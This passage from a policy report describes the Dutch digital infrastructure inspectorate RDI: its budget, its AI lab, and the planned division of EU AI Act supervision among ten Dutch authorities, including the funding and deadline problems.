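|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Own ministry, for supervision | 24.0 | 33.5 |
| Own ministry, for policy work | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| Own ministry, for projects | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Other ministries | 5.3 | 19.7 |
| **Total** | **72.1** | **97.4** |

Licence holders, from mobile operators to radio amateurs, were the RDI's largest source of income in 2023. Their contribution has since stayed flat while almost all other sources grew, so the RDI now depends more on ministries and less on fees. Part of the increase under "other ministries" is probably due to bookkeeping, because climate and energy policy had moved to a separate ministry by 2025, and that ministry accounts for €7.1 million of the total. Most of the rest came from the Ministry of the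 Interior, whose contribution rose from €1.9 million to €8.2 million.

The table gives only limited support to the minister's argument that the work had shifted towards supervision. The ministry's payments for supervision rose by 40%, but their share of the budget rose only from 33% to 34%. Some of the money from other ministries also pays for supervision, but the table doesn't show how much.

In its first year, the RDI had income of €75.2 million and costs of €79.3 million, according to the final accounts in the Staatsblad (2024). The deficit of €4.1 million was smaller than the €5.7 million in the revised budget.

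### How the RDI has described its role since

In the 2023 plan, the RDI presented itself as an inspectorate with the technical knowledge to look "under the bonnet" of the digital infrastructure. It said it would mainly supervise whole systems, such as the chain of companies behind a service, instead of one company at a time.

In *Verantwoord verweven?*, its plan for 2025–2029, the RDI is more ambitious about its place among other supervisors. It offers to take the lead in writing general frameworks that the others could use while keeping their own responsibilities. This could help companies that have to explain the same security measures to several inspectorates, but the other supervisors would have to agree, since the RDI has no authority over them.

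Suppliers are a harder problem because a fault at a little-known software supplier can disrupt an essential service, yet such suppliers often fall outside the RDI's supervision. The RDI therefore urges the companies it does supervise to take responsibility for their suppliers, and it planned research into how to give companies more formal guidance. In the Caribbean Netherlands, it promised to raise awareness even on subjects where it felt a social responsibility but had no legal task, and so could only warn and advise.

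The old radio work continues. The RDI reported that illegal use of the spectrum was increasing and that it would need to put more effort into stopping it. It also reported that large numbers of devices, even if each one meets the standard, can together produce enough background noise to stop other equipment from working properly. Testing devices one at a time cannot prevent this. Cheap electronics that consumers order directly from countries such as China make the problem worse, and the RDI wanted more inspections as well as new policy instruments to stop the supply.

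The plan also promised more openness about the RDI's decisions, a change of tone from Van Dijk's remarks to Computable a year earlier.

In the next edition, for 2026–2030, the emphasis shifted to geopolitics. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's summary for the minister, the RDI warned that the country's dependence on products and suppliers from outside the EU was making its digital infrastructure more vulnerable. The RDI also planned to check imported products more closely and committed to finding radio frequencies for the armed forces so that they could respond to military and hybrid threats.

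## How did AI come into its portfolio?

AI entered the inspectorate's portfolio through companies it already supervised. A telecom provider must keep its network secure and available whether an engineer or an algorithm routes the traffic. The RDI can therefore already check algorithms that affect the stability and security of telecom networks, as the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) confirmed in a letter to parliament. It cannot yet enforce the EU's AI Act, because the Dutch law that would give it the powers is still a proposal.

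Agentschap Telecom (AT) was studying AI well before it changed its name. *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020), a report it commissioned from the consultancy Dialogic, advised it on setting up risk-based supervision of AI. The Dutch edition, *Gebruik van en toezicht op AI toepassingen in telecominfrastructuren*, argued that AI was fundamentally changing the telecom sector and its risks, and that AT would have to adapt its knowledge, methods and policy. The agency's *Jaarbericht 2021* had a separate section on AI in the chapter on the security of networks and services.

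The RDI now dates its supervision of AI to 2021, but there was no AI law to enforce at the time. Inspectors can only have looked at AI as part of their existing tasks.

### The working group and the lab

Different supervisors oversee a bank's chatbot, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a traffic control system, and all of them were encountering AI. The state inspectorates formed a working group on AI within the Inspectieraad, the council in which they cooperate, and by 2023 the RDI was coordinating the group. More than 20 supervisors take part. According to the RDI's *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written for members of parliament in the autumn of 2024, they work together because none can supervise AI systems alone.

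AI was one of five themes in the RDI's annual plan for 2024 (Computable, 2024). The RDI and the data protection authority (AP) would lead the cooperation between Dutch supervisors, according to Legal Air's *Dutch authority announces strategic focus on AI supervision and collaboration for 2024*, an English version of the plan's AI passages. The RDI would also coordinate supervisors at European level and help to write technical standards, which turn a law's general requirements into something a company can test. In the plan, the RDI (2024) promised to analyse and act on the risks of new technology even where no legal framework existed yet, as was largely the case for AI.

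The RDI's AI Safety & Security Lab was about to open when Computable wrote about the plan, and it was operating by the autumn. Around the same time, the RDI and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on building general-purpose AI into other systems without creating security risks. Since 2025 the lab has had three parts. An "observatory" tries to spot new AI capabilities and risks early, a forensic part helps inspectors gather legally sound evidence, and a "dialogue" part participates in public debate.

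In its account of the lab's work in 2025, the RDI describes almost nothing but knowledge sharing, through workshops, conferences and support for other supervisors. It mentions no inspection that used the lab's evidence. The RDI does use AI in its own inspections, in the Firmware Vulnerability Scanner, but that tool checks products and does not supervise AI.

The RDI also chaired six meetings of European AI supervisors in 2025. It reported participants from "about 40 other member states", but the EU has only 27 members, so the RDI may have meant 40 authorities. It also worked with UNESCO and the European Commission on training supervisors to assess an AI system together with the setting in which people use it. UNESCO trained about 700 supervisors from more than 15 EU countries.

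### What the AI Act leaves to national supervisors

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements become stricter as the risk to safety, health or fundamental rights increases. Since February 2025, it has banned some practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted collection of facial images.

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have to meet requirements on matters such as data and risk management. One group is AI in products that already need an outside body's approval under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices. An AI feature in a wireless device is therefore not automatically high-risk. The other group is about 30 uses in eight listed fields, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

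There are also transparency duties. People have to know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties also started to apply, according to *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026). For everything else, each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities and make one of them the central contact point.

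### Three rounds of advice

The government asked the RDI, as chair of the working group, and the AP, as coordinating supervisor of algorithms, to propose how the Netherlands should supervise the AI Act. They sent interim advice on 7 November 2023 and 16 May 2024, and final advice on 7 November 2024. They wanted the supervisors to deal with the act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to companies.

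The first advice started from the existing division of work, in which the RDI already checked radio equipment. It also discussed the RDI as a source of specialist AI knowledge for other supervisors, a role the two authorities discussed again in both later rounds.

The *Second (interim) advice on supervisory structure AI Act* stressed urgency. The first bans were less than a year away, and the RDI and AP wanted the government to name the supervisors soon and provide money and staff in time.

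By then they had also recommended that a small group enforce the bans and the rules for the listed fields: the AP, the financial markets authority AFM, the central bank DNB and, for critical infrastructure, the RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT. Other inspectorates, such as those for education and health, would cooperate with them but would not become market surveillance authorities. The AI Act requires product supervision, in which a supervisor follows a system from its maker to the organisation that uses it, and this does not suit every inspectorate.

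The final advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), gave the RDI its largest role. The RDI would coordinate the five authorities that supervise regulated products, including itself, and report on their work to the European Commission. The advice illustrates the need for coordination with the example of a machine in a food business. The Labour Inspectorate supervises machines for professional use, but if the machine's AI fails and makes food unsafe, the food and product safety authority NVWA is involved too. It was not clear which of them would be responsible.

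The RDI would deal with AI systems that did not fit within one supervisor's domain. It might enforce the rules itself, but according to the advice it would need a legal power to do so. It would have a similar "broom function" for the private bodies that assess AI systems, handling the applications that no other authority covered.

### The cabinet's plan of April 2026

Almost a year and a half passed before the cabinet presented its plan, on 20 April 2026. It adopted most of the advice and proposed ten market surveillance authorities:

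| Subject | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM for some practices of financial institutions |
| High-risk AI in radio equipment | RDI |
| High-risk AI in other regulated products | NVWA, Labour Inspectorate, ILT or health inspectorate |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT |
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | AFM and DNB; AP outside the financial sector |
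| Courts | Procurator-general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Education, hiring, policing, migration and other listed fields | AP |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions |

The cabinet wanted companies to deal with a supervisor they already knew. For fields without an obvious supervisor, it chose the data protection authority (AP), because dividing those fields among many inspectorates would have meant giving each one new powers and expertise.

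The RDI would be the central contact point for the European Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with a question about supervision. Together with the AP, it would coordinate all ten authorities. RDI officials would also assess the bodies that certify biometric systems. Biometrics is the only listed field for which the government needs to appoint an authority to do this.

The draft AI implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, names the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy in these roles rather than the RDI, whose officials act on the minister's behalf. The two coordinators would therefore be a minister and an independent authority. This probably matters little for radio equipment, but the AI Act sets special independence requirements for supervising AI in policing, migration and democratic processes, and the cabinet gave those fields to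 the AP. The minister could set policy rules for how the AP cooperates with other supervisors, except in those fields.

The draft's article on coordination leaves out the supervisors' proposal for a power to take over cases that cross several domains. The minister and the AP would coordinate supervision and help the other authorities build up expertise, but neither could take over such a case. The RDI could bring the Labour Inspectorate and the NVWA together over the machine in the food business, but it could not decide the case for them.

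### A power grid and a job application

Suppose a grid operator buys AI software to decide when to disconnect an overloaded part of the electricity grid. If the AI is a safety component, it falls under the listed field of critical infrastructure. The RDI would probably supervise the software, because the agency already inspects the cybersecurity of energy companies. This is not yet certain, since the draft leaves the division of supervision between the RDI and the ILT to a later ministerial regulation.

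The software's maker would assess its own product before selling it. The RDI's inspectors could then test it and order corrections, much as they can with a security camera. If the software broke the rules, they could fine the company responsible, up to the AI Act's maximum, and charge it for the cost of their work. They would supervise both the maker and the grid operator, because the same authority oversees a system's development, sale and use. The AP would remain responsible for privacy if the software processed household meter readings.

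The draft's article on registering high-risk AI in critical infrastructure contains only the letters "PM", a placeholder for text still to come.

An employer might use AI to rank job applicants. Employment is also a listed field, but the AP would decide such a case. Its inspectors would have much the same powers as the RDI's, and a decision would need the vote of the board member responsible for AI. The cabinet wants to keep this work separate from the AP's enforcement of privacy law. Under that law, the AP can already act if the employer processes applicants' data unlawfully. The AP would probably consult the Labour Inspectorate, which knows the field, and, if it suspected discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

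The RDI's part would be small. If an employer contacted the wrong supervisor, the RDI could refer them to the AP. It could also lend the AP technical expertise.

### Can ten supervisors apply one law?

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) records questions that five parliamentary groups put to the cabinet about the plan. The VVD objected that the cabinet had explained how it would divide the supervision but had not justified dividing it. That is a little harsh, since the cabinet did argue in its letter that companies would keep the supervisor they know. But this argument is strongest for regulated products and finance, and weaker for a company whose AI product is used in several sectors.

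The CDA wanted to know how companies and citizens would find the right authority. The central contact point at least partly addresses this. JA21 asked which supervisor would have the final say when powers overlapped, and how the RDI and the AP could force the others to cooperate.

The draft act would require all the authorities to agree on and publish a cooperation protocol, including arrangements for interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. They could also share information where their work required it. These provisions meet the RDI's request, in its 2024 position paper, for a legal basis for compulsory cooperation and information exchange. However, the draft's rules on cooperation don't include a way to settle disputes, so JA21's question about who has the final say remains open.

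The AFM found the act basically workable but wanted changes to the division of tasks, capacity and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026). The division of tasks in the financial sector does need some attention, because the cabinet's letter has both the AFM and DNB supervising transparency duties, while the draft act names the AFM and the AP but not DNB.

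The AFM's comments were part of a round of feasibility tests, which the cabinet requested from all the intended supervisors, including the RDI. The RDI had already advised the ministry on whether the act was workable while civil servants were drafting it.

### New deadlines and missing money

The AI Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 in the listed fields and from August 2027 in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The December 2027 date now applies to the listed fields. From then, some organisations will have to carry out a test before using high-risk AI, and the AP has urged them to start preparing, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026).

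The delay helps the RDI more than the AP. Both areas that the RDI would supervise, radio equipment and critical infrastructure, come under the high-risk rules. The AP would also have to enforce the bans and the transparency duties, which already apply.

The cabinet had accepted in April that the implementing act would probably be late. PRO called this a pattern in digital legislation, and the Netherlands was almost two years late with NIS2. After the public consultation, the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned to have a revised bill ready for the cabinet around the summer of 2026. The Council of State would then advise on it before it went to parliament.

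Until the act takes effect, the RDI has to rely on older laws. It can intervene when an AI system endangers a telecom network or an energy company's security, or when a wireless device breaks the radio rules. It can't fine anyone for breaking the AI Act, although that law binds companies directly.

The RDI can also give advice. Since 2024, it and the AP have led a pilot for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies discuss with supervisors how unclear rules apply to a new product. The AI Act requires every member state to have such a sandbox. In 2025 the RDI and the AP agreed with the other supervisors on a design for the permanent version, which the RDI expected to start during 2026. Participants would get legal and technical advice but no computing facilities, data or exemption from the rules. The VVD asked whether the whole country could become a sandbox, though all the rules would still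 apply.

The supervisors had asked for money in every round since at least May 2024. In its position paper, the RDI suggested a central government fund, because each ministry normally pays for its own inspectorates and AI supervision cuts across all of them. In April 2026, the cabinet left open whether the new tasks would need extra money or supervisors would have to move money from other work. It said the bill could go to the lower house only once it was fully funded.

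By the autumn of 2026 the government had still reserved no money for AI supervision from 2028, as El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) and a third member, Zwinkels, noted in their amended motion of 17 November, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig*. They pointed out that the AI Act obliges member states to give their supervisors sufficient resources, and asked the government to report before the spring budget of 2027 on what was needed. If the government settles the funding only then, parliament will have little time to pass the Dutch act before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The funding gap would begin a month later, at the start of the first full year in which the RDI is due to supervise AI in critical infrastructure.
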